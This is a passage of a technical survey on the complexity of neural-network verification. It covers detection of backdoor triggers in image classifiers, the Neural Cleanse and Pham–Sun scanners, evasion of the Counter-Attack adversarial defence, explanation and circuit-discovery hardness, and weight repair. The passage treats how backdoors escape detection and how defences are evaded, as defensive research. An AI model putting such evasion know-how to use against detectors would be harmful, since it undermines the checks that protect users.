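with $\neg u$ repeated so that each clause has three literals. Here $m=2$, so class 2 scores $\tfrac32$. If $u=0$, the literal $\neg u$ has the value 1 and fills both clauses on its own. If $u=1$, it has the value 0, and the clauses depend only on $v$:

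| $u$ | $v$ | First clause | Second clause | Score of class 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 | 2 | class 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | class 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | class 2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | class 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | class 2 |

For $u=1$, the score of class 1 is $\min(1,|2v-1|)$, which is at most 1 for every real $v$. So $u=1$ is a trigger and $u=0$ is not, as the statement requires.

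### Real-valued triggers

The proof fails if the trigger may take any real value. A patch input of $\tfrac12$ gives both $u$ and $\neg u$ the value 0, so neither literal contributes to any clause, and the score of class 1 stays low even though $\tfrac12$ corresponds to no truth value. Wurm's counterexample is the formula with the single clause $(u\vee\neg u\vee u)$. Both truth values of $u$ satisfy it, so no Boolean trigger exists. But at $u=\tfrac12$ the network outputs 0, which is below $m-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

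This clause is always true, but deleting such clauses is not enough to avoid the failure, as a second example derived in the same way shows. The statement "there is a $u$ such that for all $v$, $u$ equals $v$" is false, and its negated formula is $(u\vee u\vee v)\wedge(\neg u\vee\neg u\vee\neg v)$. At $u=\tfrac12$, the score of class 1 is again $\min(1,|2v-1|)$, which is always below class 2's score of $\tfrac32$. Every real value of $u$ strictly between $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac58$ is a trigger for this network, but neither 0 nor 1 is.

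The interval contains 64 of the 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image, so a finite alphabet alone does not make the reduction sound. The alphabet $\{0,1\}$ does. For 8-bit images, a small addition repairs it. Pass each patch input $z$ through

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(255z-127)-\mathrm{ReLU}(255z-128)$$

before it enters the CNF network. This is 0 for the grey levels $0,\dots,127$ and 1 for the levels $128,\dots,255$, so every permitted trigger encodes a truth assignment, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged.

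No continuous function can round all real numbers in this way, because it must take the value $\tfrac12$ somewhere. Wurm proves that the real-valued problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$ and lists its hardness as open, remarking that a proof would have to defeat the strategy of setting inputs to $\tfrac12$. A penalty appears to defeat that strategy. The following argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

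Let $d(t)$ again be the distance from $t$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and change the score of class 1 to

$$M_\varphi(z)+6m\sum_{a\in I} d(z_a).$$

A Boolean trigger that worked before still works, because its penalty is zero. A real-valued trigger $\tau$ can be rounded to a Boolean assignment $\sigma$. Each literal value changes at most twice as fast as its input, and a variable occurs at most $3m$ times, so moving the input $z_a$ from $\sigma_a$ to $\tau_a$ lowers $M_\varphi$ by at most $6m\,d(\tau_a)$. The penalty makes up for this loss, so if some $v$ satisfied $\varphi$ together with $\sigma$, class 1 would still score at least $m$ at $\tau$ and $v$, and $\tau$ would not be a trigger. So a real-valued trigger exists exactly when a Boolean one does, which would make the real-valued problem $\Sigma_2^p$-complete as well.

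This outcome fits with *Computing over the reals with addition and order* (Cucker and Koiran, 1994), which showed that quantifying over real numbers and over $\{0,1\}$ are equivalent in a model of computation with linear operations. Although the real-valued and Boolean questions have equal complexity, their answers can differ for a given network. For example, for the "$u$ equals $v$" network, the answer can be "yes" over the reals but "no" over $\{0,1\}$.

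### Why polynomially many robustness queries are not enough

A robustness verifier answers universal questions about a network, so it can serve as an NP oracle. Suppose a polynomial-time program could decide trigger detection by calling such a verifier, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Because trigger detection is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, similar programs could then decide every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. Reversing their final answers would decide every problem in $\Pi_2^p$, so the two classes would be equal. Arora and Barak show that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

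Wurm concludes that backdoor detection is provably harder than robustness certification. This assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and it concerns the worst case, unlike the cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient detector can find. Wurm's statement that no "bounded" number of queries is enough should be read as "polynomially bounded", since a verifier that checks every possible trigger one by one is complete.

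A less wasteful complete method, familiar from solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, keeps a list of images, which is empty at first:

1. Find a trigger that works on every image in the list. If there is none, answer "no".
2. Ask the verifier whether this trigger works on every image. If it does, answer "yes".
3. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

For the statement "there is a $u$ such that for all $v$, $u$ equals $v$", the method might first try $u=0$. The verifier returns $v=1$, which leaves only $u=1$. The verifier then returns $v=0$. No Boolean trigger works on both images, so the answer is "no". With real-valued triggers, step 1 could propose $u=\tfrac12$, and the answer would be "yes".

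Each counterexample rules out at least one trigger, so the method always finishes when the alphabet is finite. Step 1 is an NP search, and step 2 is a coNP check. By the argument above, the number of rounds can't always be polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### What trigger scanners check

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger for each class. It represents a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $\mu$ with values between 0 and 1, and replaces each pixel $x$ by $(1-\mu)x+\mu\Delta$. Gradient descent then minimises the classification error for the target class plus a multiple of the sum of the mask values. Neural Cleanse adjusts this multiple so that more than 99 percent of a set of clean images are classified as the target. It reports a class as infected if its mask is much smaller than the others, with an anomaly index above 2. The index is based on how far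 the mask size lies from the median.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and measured indices above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The method also flagged 23 uninfected classes among the 1,283 in one face-recognition network and one uninfected class in another. The full search on the first network took 5.2 hours, and stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours.

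In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) aim to prove that no trigger exists. For every position of a small patch, their tool treats the patch pixels as real variables between 0 and 1 and bounds the network's behaviour on $K$ sampled images by linear inequalities. If no patch values at any position satisfy the inequalities for all $K$ images at once, no trigger works on all of them. The inequalities allow more behaviour than the network has, so a solution may be spurious. When there is a solution, the tool therefore searches for a working trigger by numerical optimisation.

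| | Trigger values | Images | Success required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurm's trigger question | finite alphabet | all inputs in a region | all |
| Pham and Sun, inner check | real, 0 to 1 | $K$ sampled images | all $K$ |
| Neural Cleanse | real, blended with the image | clean sample | over 99% |

Wurm calls Pham and Sun's problem essentially the same as the trigger question, but their problem uses a sample instead of a region, which removes the second quantifier. For ReLU networks, their inner check approximates the NP-complete list version above. The question behind Neural Cleanse is also in NP if it asks for a mask of limited total size, because a new variable for the product $\mu\Delta$ makes the replaced pixels linear in the unknowns. If $x$ ranged over a whole region, $\mu x$ would be a product of two quantified variables, and Sontag's theorem would not cover the question.

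If an exact check shows that no real-valued trigger works on the sample, then no trigger from a finite alphabet works on any region containing the sample. However, a trigger that works on the sample may fail on an image outside it.

Pham and Sun ran the inner check on 51 MNIST networks trained on clean data, with 100 images, a 3-by-3 patch and each of the ten digits as the target. In 455 of the 510 cases, it proved that no trigger existed. These proofs don't rule out imperfect backdoors. A trigger that works on 97 percent of images has only about a 5 percent chance of working on all 100 randomly chosen images, so the check could correctly find that no trigger works on all 100 even though the network is backdoored.

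The full method therefore draws small samples repeatedly. If a trigger had a success rate of 90 percent, it would work on all of five random images at least 59 percent of the time, so at most 41 percent of such samples would admit no trigger. The tool reports that the network is safe when the share without a trigger is clearly higher than 41 percent. For one ReLU network and the target digit 0, this took 95 samples. The conclusion is statistical, with error rates set to 1 percent in the experiments. With these settings, the method found both ReLU networks safe for all ten digits. The average time per digit was 32 minutes for a network with three hidden layers of 10 nodes and 5.7 hours for one with five layers of 50.

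Other detectors avoid searching over all triggers by making stronger assumptions. The method in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) needs data that includes the trigger, so a buyer who has only clean images can't use it. In its experiments, it was enough for the trigger to appear in 1 percent of the samples. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that patch searches can also miss triggers that change an image's style instead of adding a fixed pattern of pixels.

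### Reconstructed triggers that nobody planted

Scanners often reconstruct triggers that differ from the planted ones, or find triggers in clean networks. Wurm suggests that this may happen because a search over continuous values can settle on values like the proof's $\tfrac12$, which activate neither a feature nor its opposite and which no real trigger could have. The network for "$u$ equals $v$" shows that this can happen when pixels can only be black or white. With 256 grey levels, however, a pixel can take values very close to $\tfrac12$, so an attacker could use the trigger that a continuous search finds in that network.

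The explanation fits the mask in Neural Cleanse better than it fits the pixel values. A mask value of $\tfrac12$ mixes the original pixel equally with the trigger's, whereas the planted triggers in these tests either cover a pixel completely or leave it unchanged.

The experiments also point to other causes. In the MNIST network, the reconstructed mask had a total size of 12, compared with 16 for the planted square. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute such differences to the penalty on large masks and to the network possibly not learning the trigger's exact shape during training. In a face-recognition network with a different type of backdoor, the reconstructed mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger, and was in a different part of the image. They attribute this to the attack method, which tied the backdoor to particular internal neurons that many patterns can activate.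 All the reconstructed triggers succeeded on more than 97.5 percent of images, so they exploit real weaknesses of the networks.

Pham and Sun found triggers for the digits 2 and 5 in a clean network with tanh activations, at a required success rate of 80 percent. They suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most images and can exist without a backdoor. One could test Wurm's explanation by rounding the entries of each reconstructed mask to 0 or 1 and each pixel to a permitted grey level, then checking for a large drop in the success rate, which would support the explanation.

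## Other second-level questions about a fixed network

Like trigger detection, four other questions about a network with fixed weights alternate two quantifiers:

| Question | Quantifiers | Published status |
|---|---|---|
| Does some adversarial input near $x$ itself resist small changes? | $\exists$ input $\forall$ neighbours | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does every input have a small change that alters its class? | $\forall$ input $\exists$ change | in $\Pi_2^p$, hardness open |
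| Do two groups of inputs produce nearly the same set of outputs? | $\forall$ input $\exists$ input | in $\Pi_2^p$, completeness conjectured |
| Do some $k$ features of an input fix its class, whatever the others are? | $\exists$ features $\forall$ other values | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

For the two middle rows, short constructions from the CNF network appear to prove completeness as well.

### A defence that attacks its own inputs

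The first question comes from Counter-Attack, Marro and Lombardi's defence that runs while a classifier is in use. For each input $x$, it runs an exact attack to find the nearest input of another class. If that input is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$, Counter-Attack rejects $x$. Otherwise it returns the network's class. A slower but more reliable classifier, such as a person, can handle the rejected inputs.

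No attack within distance $\varepsilon$ can get past this defence. Suppose that an attacker starts from $x$ and finds an input $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it that has a different class. Distance is symmetric, so $x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$. The exact attack on $x'$ therefore finds $x$ or something nearer, and Counter-Attack rejects $x'$. (The printed theorem covers radii "greater than or equal to" $\varepsilon$, but its proof is about radii of at most $\varepsilon$.)

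The argument works for any classifier, but a fragile one will have many of its ordinary inputs rejected. An attacker who is satisfied with a rejection can still cause one by moving an input close to a decision boundary.

The guarantee partly carries over to other norms. Counter-Attack with radius $\varepsilon$ in the maximum norm also stops Euclidean attacks of size up to $\varepsilon$, because a vector's Euclidean length is at least its largest coordinate. With a Euclidean radius of $\varepsilon$ and $n$ inputs, the defence stops maximum-norm attacks only of size up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, which is $\varepsilon/28$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

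Running an exact attack is NP-hard, so a practical version of the defence would need a substitute. If it uses a fast heuristic attack, it rejects only inputs that have adversarial neighbours, but it accepts those whose neighbours the attack misses. If it instead uses certified lower bounds on the robustness radius, it keeps its guarantee but rejects some robust inputs.

### Evading Counter-Attack from further away

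An attacker who may move further than $\varepsilon$, up to some $\varepsilon'$, needs an adversarial input that is itself locally robust. With $f$ for the network's class, the question is whether

$$\exists x'\ \big(\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon',\ f(x')\ne f(x)\big)\quad \forall x''\ \big(\|x''-x'\|\le\varepsilon\big):\quad f(x'')=f(x').$$

Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for inputs of finite precision, meaning that all inputs have the same number of bits and different inputs are at least some distance $\mu>0$ apart. The problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$ because one can guess $x'$, which has few bits, and ask an NP oracle whether $x'$ has a neighbour of another class.

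The hardness proof starts from a statement "there is a $u$ such that for all $v$, $R(u,v)$ is false", where $R$ is a 3-CNF formula. Each input coordinate encodes one bit of $u$ and one bit of $v$. The half of $[0,1]$ containing the coordinate gives the bit of $u$, and the quarter within that half gives the bit of $v$. An input has class 1 if any coordinate is exactly ½ or if it encodes a pair that makes $R$ true. All other inputs have class 2, including those with a coordinate at 0, ¼, ¾ or 1.

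Take one bit each for $u$ and $v$, let $R$ be "not $u$, and $v$", and let inputs be multiples of 1/8:

| Input | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(u,v)$ | – | (0,0) | – | (0,1) | – | (1,0) | – | (1,1) | – |
| Class | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The attacker starts at ½, which has class 1, and may move by ½. Counter-Attack uses the radius 3/8. The input 0 has class 2, but its neighbour 3/8 has class 1, so Counter-Attack rejects it. The input 1 has only class-2 neighbours, from 5/8 to 1, so the attack succeeds with it. It is the only input that works, and it corresponds to $u=1$, the only value that makes $R$ false for both values of $v$.

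In general, an evading input must have every coordinate more than 3/8 away from ½, which fixes the attacker's choice of $u$. Its neighbourhood still reaches both quarters of the chosen half in every coordinate, so the "for all" covers every value of $v$.

The reduction relies on finite precision when the network tests whether a coordinate equals ½. A continuous function can't do this on all real numbers, but on a grid with spacing $\mu$, $(\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\mu))/\mu$ rises from 0 to 1 between two adjacent grid points.

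Running an ordinary network takes polynomial time, and attacking it is NP-complete. With the Counter-Attack defense, both tasks are one level harder: running the classifier is NP-hard, and evading it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Attacking a classifier can't be more than one level harder than running it, because an attacker can guess an adversarial input and then run the defended classifier on it.

Marro and Lombardi caution that evasion is probably easy in practice when $\varepsilon'$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$. For example, any two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are within distance 1 in the maximum norm, so an attacker with $\varepsilon'=1$ can submit any robustly classified image of another class. They regard this as an extreme case, in which the defender chose a poor threshold or the adversarial inputs look very different from genuine ones.

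### Evasion with real-valued inputs

Evasion also appears to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for real-valued inputs, at least in the maximum norm. The membership lemma gives the upper bound. The hardness argument below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result. It reuses the penalty from the argument about real-valued triggers.

Start from a statement $\exists u\,\forall v\,\psi(u,v)$, let $\varphi$ be the 3-CNF negation of $\psi$ with $m$ clauses, and set $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon'=2$. The attacker starts at the origin. Before the inputs enter the CNF network $M_\varphi$, the new network transforms them:

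- An input $t$ for a $u$-variable becomes $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(t+1)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, which rises from 0 at $t=-1$ to 1 at $t=1$ and is constant elsewhere.
- An input for a $v$-variable becomes its distance from the nearest even integer. A few ReLUs compute this on $[-3,3]$, the only range that matters.

Class 1 has the score $M_\varphi(z)+6m\sum_a d(z_a)$, where $z$ denotes the transformed values, $a$ runs over the $u$-variables, and $d(z_a)$ is the distance from $z_a$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Class 2 has the score $m-\tfrac12$. At the origin every $z_a$ is ½, so the penalty $6m\sum_a d(z_a)$ is at least $3m$ and the network outputs class 1.

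If some assignment to $u$ makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, the attacker moves each $u$-input to 2 for "true" or −2 for "false". Changes of up to 1 then leave every $z_a$ at exactly 1 or 0. The score of class 1 is therefore at most $m-1$ throughout the neighbourhood, and the input gets through.

Conversely, suppose an evading input exists, and round its values $z_a$ to an assignment. Every interval of length 2 contains an even and an odd integer, so changes of up to 1 can give the $v$-variables any truth values. If some $v$ satisfied $\varphi$ together with the rounded assignment, class 1 would score at least $m$ at the corresponding neighbour, because the penalty makes up for the rounding, and Counter-Attack would have rejected the input. So no such $v$ exists, and the original statement is true.

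### Networks that are robust nowhere

Wurm asks whether a network is vulnerable everywhere in an input region $A$, meaning that for every $x\in A$ some change to $x$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ alters the class the network assigns.

This property alternates quantifiers because the change may depend on the input ($\forall x\,\exists\tau$), whereas ordinary global robustness does not. A universal perturbation reverses their order because the same change must work on all inputs ($\exists\tau\,\forall x$).

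If a universal perturbation fools the network on every input, then the network is not robust at any input, but the converse is false. Suppose a network with a one-dimensional input alternates between two classes on stripes of width 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.6$. Every input is within 0.5 of another stripe, so some perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$ fools the network on it, but a single shift of 0.6 moves only 60 percent of the inputs into the next stripe.

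Wurm leaves open whether this $\Pi_2^p$ question is also $\Pi_2^p$-hard. A small addition to the evasion construction appears to show that it is for the maximum norm. Add an input $w$, let $t(w)$ be its distance from the nearest even integer, and subtract $L\,t(w)$ from the score of class 1, where $L$ is large enough to make class 2 win whenever $t(w)=1$. Let $A$ be the box of inputs whose coordinates all lie between −2 and 2, and let $\varepsilon=1$. Every input then has a neighbour of class 2, so a robust input must have class 2 throughout its neighbourhood, including the points with $t(w)=0$. By the argument for evasion, such an input exists exactly when the original statement is true. Nowhere-robustness would therefore be $\Pi_2^p$-complete.

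A local robustness proof for a single image in the region is enough to disprove nowhere-robustness. Finding a successful attack on every test image doesn't prove nowhere-robustness, because the region contains other inputs. Wurm notes that a safety case would need a proof of nowhere-robustness to argue that a system always requires a fallback.

### Output indistinguishability

Wurm considers non-interference, which forbids the private part of an input any effect on the output, too strict for trained networks. They will usually fail it by some tiny amount if the private part correlates with anything in the training data. He proposes comparing the outputs of two groups of inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, such as people with and without a protected attribute:

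$$\forall x\in A_1\ \exists x'\in A_2:\ d(N(x),N(x'))\le\delta,\quad\text{and the same with } A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ exchanged.}$$

This says that the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of outputs is at most $\delta$.

Requiring the output to change by at most $\delta$ when only the private part changes takes a single "for all" block, so checking this is in coNP for the maximum norm. The second quantifier appears because the definition doesn't say which member of $A_2$ to compare with a given member of $A_1$, not because of the tolerance $\delta$. For example, suppose a network outputs $x$ for one group and $1-x$ for the other, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Changing the group can change the output by 1, but both groups produce every value from 0 to 1, so the distance between the two sets is 0.

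Wurm proves that the problem is in $\Pi_2^p$ and conjectures that it is complete. He sees an obstacle in the inner "exists", which ranges over real numbers. The CNF network appears to overcome it, because no real input satisfies more clauses than the input it rounds to. The following derivation starts from a statement $\forall u\,\exists v\,\varphi(u,v)$ with $\varphi$ in 3-CNF, whose truth is $\Pi_2^p$-complete to decide. The network has inputs $z$ for all the variables and one more input $r$, all between 0 and 1, and an input $s$ that is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. It outputs the values $z_a$ of the $u$-variables together with

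$$\min\Big(r,\ s+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(M_\varphi(z)+6m\textstyle\sum_a d(z_a)-(m-1)\big)\Big).$$

In the first group, the last output is $r$, so it takes every value from 0 to 1 whatever the $z_a$ are. In the second group, the last output reaches 1 only if some values of the $v$-variables raise the ReLU term to 1. When the $z_a$ are Boolean, such values exist exactly when some $v$ satisfies $\varphi$. When the $z_a$ are fractional, the penalty ensures that any $v$ that works for the rounded values also works for the fractional ones. The two sets of outputs are therefore identical exactly when the statement is true, which proves hardness for $\delta=0$. Multiplying the outputs $z_a$ by a large constant extends the proof to positive values such as $\delta=\tfrac14$.

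The property is a weaker privacy guarantee than Wurm suggests, because the definition compares only which outputs are possible, not how often they occur. He writes that no observer of the outputs could separate the two groups by more than $\delta$. But if 99 percent of one group scored near 1 and 99 percent of the other near 0, an observer could usually guess the group, even if both groups produced every score between 0 and 1.

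### The smallest explanation of a prediction

A bank that turns down a loan application might have to explain which facts about the applicant settled the decision. One such explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values determine the network's output whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs and a yes-or-no output, deciding whether a prediction has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

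For example, let a network approve an application when

$$x_1+1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_2)\ \ge\ \tfrac12.$$

On 0/1 inputs, this means that feature 1 is present or that features 2 and 3 agree. The network approves the input (1, 1, 1), and the sets of features give the following results:

| Features held at 1 | Sufficient? | Input that the network turns down |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0, 1, 0) |
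| 2 | no | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | no | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 | yes | |
| 2 and 3 | yes | |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or all three | yes | |

Two of the sufficient reasons, {1} and {2, 3}, are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature makes them insufficient. Only {1} has the smallest size.

Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by a technical reduction from a problem about Boolean formulas called Shortest Implicant Core. A simpler reduction, derived here from the definitions, starts from $\exists u\,\forall v\,\psi(u,v)$, where $u$ has $n$ variables. The classifier has two features $p_i$ and $q_i$ for each $u_i$ and one feature for each $v$-variable. It follows three rules in order:

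1. If $p_i=q_i=0$ for some $i$, the output is 0.
2. Otherwise, if $p_i=q_i=1$ for some $i$, the output is 1.
3. Otherwise, the output is the truth value of $\psi(u,v)$, where $u_i$ is true if $p_i=1$ and false if $q_i=1$.

A ReLU network of polynomial size can compute this, because Barceló and colleagues show how to convert any Boolean circuit into one. The input to explain has all features equal to 1, so its output is 1, and the size limit is $k=n$. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each pair, since otherwise setting both to 0 would change the output. With only $n$ features allowed, it contains exactly one from each pair and none for $v$, so it encodes an assignment to $u$. Setting the other feature in each pair to 0 leaves the output equal to $\psi(u,v)$, which must be 1 for every $v$. Conversely, any $u$ that makes $\psi$ true for every $v$ gives a sufficient reason.

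### Smallest and subset-minimal reasons

Checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because one counterexample refutes sufficiency. Finding a subset-minimal reason takes only $n$ such checks for an input with $n$ features. The algorithm starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining features are still a sufficient reason. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient reason keeps it sufficient, so a feature that couldn't be removed from a larger set still can't be removed after later deletions.

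The result depends on the order in which we try to drop features. In the example, the order 1, 2, 3 leaves {2, 3}, while the order 3, 2, 1 leaves {1}. Some order always leads to a smallest reason, but there are $n!$ orders. By the argument used for triggers, no method with polynomially many checks can always find a smallest reason unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. As with patches of a fixed number of pixels, the question drops to coNP if $k$ is fixed, but there can still be many sets to check, about 80 million for 784 pixels and $k=3$.

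Simpler models show how each quantifier contributes to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues prove that for decision trees, checking a reason takes polynomial time but finding a smallest one is NP-hard. For a perceptron, a network without hidden layers, both tasks take polynomial time because the weights rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, and it is enough to check the top $k$. Such a ranking is not enough for even a small ensemble of perceptrons. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that the smallest-reason problem is already $\Sigma_2^p$-hard for ensembles of five.

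An explanation can also cover the whole model instead of one prediction. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if it is sufficient for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set has this property is coNP-hard even for perceptrons. For ReLU networks the check is still in coNP, because "for every input" and "for all values of the other features" are both universal quantifiers and can be combined into one.

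Finding the smallest set is then easier than for one prediction. A global sufficient reason must contain every feature that ever affects the output, and these features together are sufficient, so they form the only subset-minimal set. To show that this set has more than $k$ features, a certificate can list $k+1$ features and, for each one, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Deciding whether a global reason of size at most $k$ exists is therefore in coNP.

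### Finding circuits inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by its internal parts. A circuit is a subset of the neurons, and it is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output on its own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, find that many versions of the search for circuits are NP-hard or $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Restricting the search to shallow networks does not generally help, and several versions are also hard to approximate.

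As with explanations, the quantifiers depend on which inputs the circuit has to match the network on. For one given input, a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, so deciding whether a circuit of bounded size exists is in NP. For all 0/1 inputs, the question becomes whether there is a circuit of bounded size such that for every input the two outputs match, which is in $\Sigma_2^p$.

Dropping neurons one at a time can fail even for a single input, because adding neurons to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Suppose three hidden neurons each have the value 1 and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is 1. Removing any one neuron changes the output to 0 or 2, so this method keeps all three, even though the first neuron alone gives the correct output.

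Adolfi and colleagues therefore also study quasi-minimal circuits, which are sufficient and contain at least one known neuron whose removal makes them insufficient, but may also contain unnecessary neurons. For a given input, such a circuit is easy to find if the empty circuit gives the wrong output. A simple procedure removes neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output first changes, then puts the last one back. In the example, this procedure stops immediately and returns all three neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

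## Questions that range over the network's own weights

In some verification questions, the weights themselves are the unknowns, rather than the inputs, triggers or features as in the questions so far. For example, a developer may look for weights that make a classifier robust. A thief may look for a slightly different network that no longer carries the owner's watermark. A hardware engineer may want to know whether drifting weights on an analogue chip can make a controller unsafe.

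The complexity of these questions depends on the set of allowed weights as well as the quantifiers. If each weight comes from a finite list, a certificate can include the chosen weights, which leaves a question about a fixed network. If a weight can be any real number in an interval, it is an unknown that multiplies other unknowns, so the constraints become polynomial instead of linear.

| Question | Weights from finite lists | Weights from real intervals |
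|---|---|---|
| Can some permitted weights and some input give an unsafe output? | NP-complete | $\exists\mathbb R$-complete |
| Are all outputs safe for all permitted weights? | coNP-complete | $\forall\mathbb R$-complete |
| Do some permitted weights make all outputs safe? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | in $\exists\forall\mathbb R$, completeness conjectured |

The class $\exists\forall\mathbb R$ is the real-number counterpart of $\Sigma_2^p$. A problem in this class is to decide whether there are real numbers $x$ such that a polynomial condition is true for all real $y$. The first two finite-list entries follow from the definitions, since weights and an activation pattern certify an unsafe output, and the problem is already hard when each list has only one element. The third finite-list entry depends on a derivation given below. The right-hand column comes from Wurm's 2026 paper.

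### Parameters that make one input robust

Marro and Lombardi ask whether a classifier has parameters (weights and biases) that make it robust around one given input $x$. An instance consists of $x$, a radius $\varepsilon$, a ReLU network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a polynomial-time function $V$ that outputs 1 exactly when $\theta$ is valid. The intended question is whether

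$$\exists\theta:\quad V(\theta)=1\ \wedge\ \forall x'\ \big(\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big):\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x).$$

They prove that this problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for finite-precision inputs.

The printed theorem has "implies" where this formula has "and". An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so any invalid $\theta$ would satisfy the printed condition, and the answer would be "yes" for every network that has an invalid parameter set. The appendix requires $V(\theta)=1$ in its proofs of both membership in $\Sigma_2^p$ and hardness, so the error is in the theorem's statement, not in the main proof.

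The validity function is essential because, if all parameters were valid, a developer could make the network perfectly robust by setting the last layer's weights to zero, which gives every input the same class. Membership in $\Sigma_2^p$ also requires valid parameter sets to have polynomial length. This condition is implicit in the theorem and holds if the parameters have a fixed number format.

Hardness follows by a reduction from deciding whether a statement of the form "there is a $u$ such that for all $v$, $R(u,v)$ is false" holds, where $R$ is a 3-CNF formula. The network has one adjustable parameter for each $u$-variable, which must be 0 or 1, and one input for each $v$-variable, which counts as true if it is above ½ and false otherwise. The network assigns class 1 if $R$ is true for these values and class 2 otherwise, except that the starting point, where every input is ½, always gets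 class 2. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the neighbourhood is the whole cube, so the network is robust at the starting point exactly when the parameters make $R$ false for every $v$.

The exception for the starting point prevents a false "yes". Some parameters might make $R$ true for every $v$. Without the exception, all inputs would then get class 1, and the network would count as robust.

If $R$ is "not $u$, and $v$", the parameter 1 gives class 2 everywhere and is a solution. The parameter 0 is not a solution, because inputs above ½ get class 1. If $R$ is just "$v$", neither parameter is a solution, but under the printed implication the invalid value 7 would count as one.

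A short derivation using the CNF network extends the proof to real-valued inputs. It adds a clause $(t\vee t\vee t)$ with a new input $t$ to a formula with $m$ clauses, and gives class 2 the constant score $m+\tfrac12$. At the starting point the new clause contributes 0, so class 2 has the higher score there for all parameter values. Class 1 has the higher score somewhere in the cube exactly when the parameters extend to an assignment that satisfies the formula.

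### Does this explain why defences fail?

Researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples, and others have soon broken them. Marro and Lombardi offer their theorem as an explanation. It shows that finding robust parameters is harder in the worst case than attacking a network whose parameters are given, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. They note that formulas with an $\exists\forall$ prefix are much harder for solvers in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems, and they conjecture that robust training is similar.

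The theorem only weakly supports this explanation. It concerns networks that encode formulas and does not require accuracy on ordinary data. It also covers only training, whereas several of the broken defences that Marro and Lombardi list are detectors and input purifiers, which act while the classifier is in use.

A more serious problem is that nobody had proved the broken defences robust. Checking robustness at one input is coNP-complete, which puts it at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. The extra quantifier could explain why robust networks are hard to find, but not why developers believed that fragile networks were robust. Marro and Lombardi also point to simpler advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished model and needs to succeed on only one input. The defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

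### Repair with weights from a finite list

When a network fails verification, engineers often want to change only a few weights, so that most of the existing safety evidence still applies. Wurm's repair problem is to decide whether changing at most $k$ weights to permitted values can make every allowed input give an allowed output. If the permitted values form a finite grid, a machine can guess the changes and use an NP oracle to check the new network, so the problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$. Wurm conjectures that it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

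The trigger reduction appears to prove the conjecture for finite grids. The derivation again starts from $\exists u\,\forall v\,\psi(u,v)$ and the 3-CNF negation $\varphi$ of $\psi$, with $m$ clauses. It adds an input that the specification fixes at 1 and, for each $u$-variable, an edge from this input to the point where the CNF network $M_\varphi$ takes in that variable. These edges have weight 0, and a repair may change any of them to 1. All other weights are fixed, $k$ is the number of $u$-variables, and the specification requires $M_\varphi\le m-\tfrac12$. A repair exists exactly when some $u$ makes $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, that is, when the original statement is true.

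### Smaller networks with the same function

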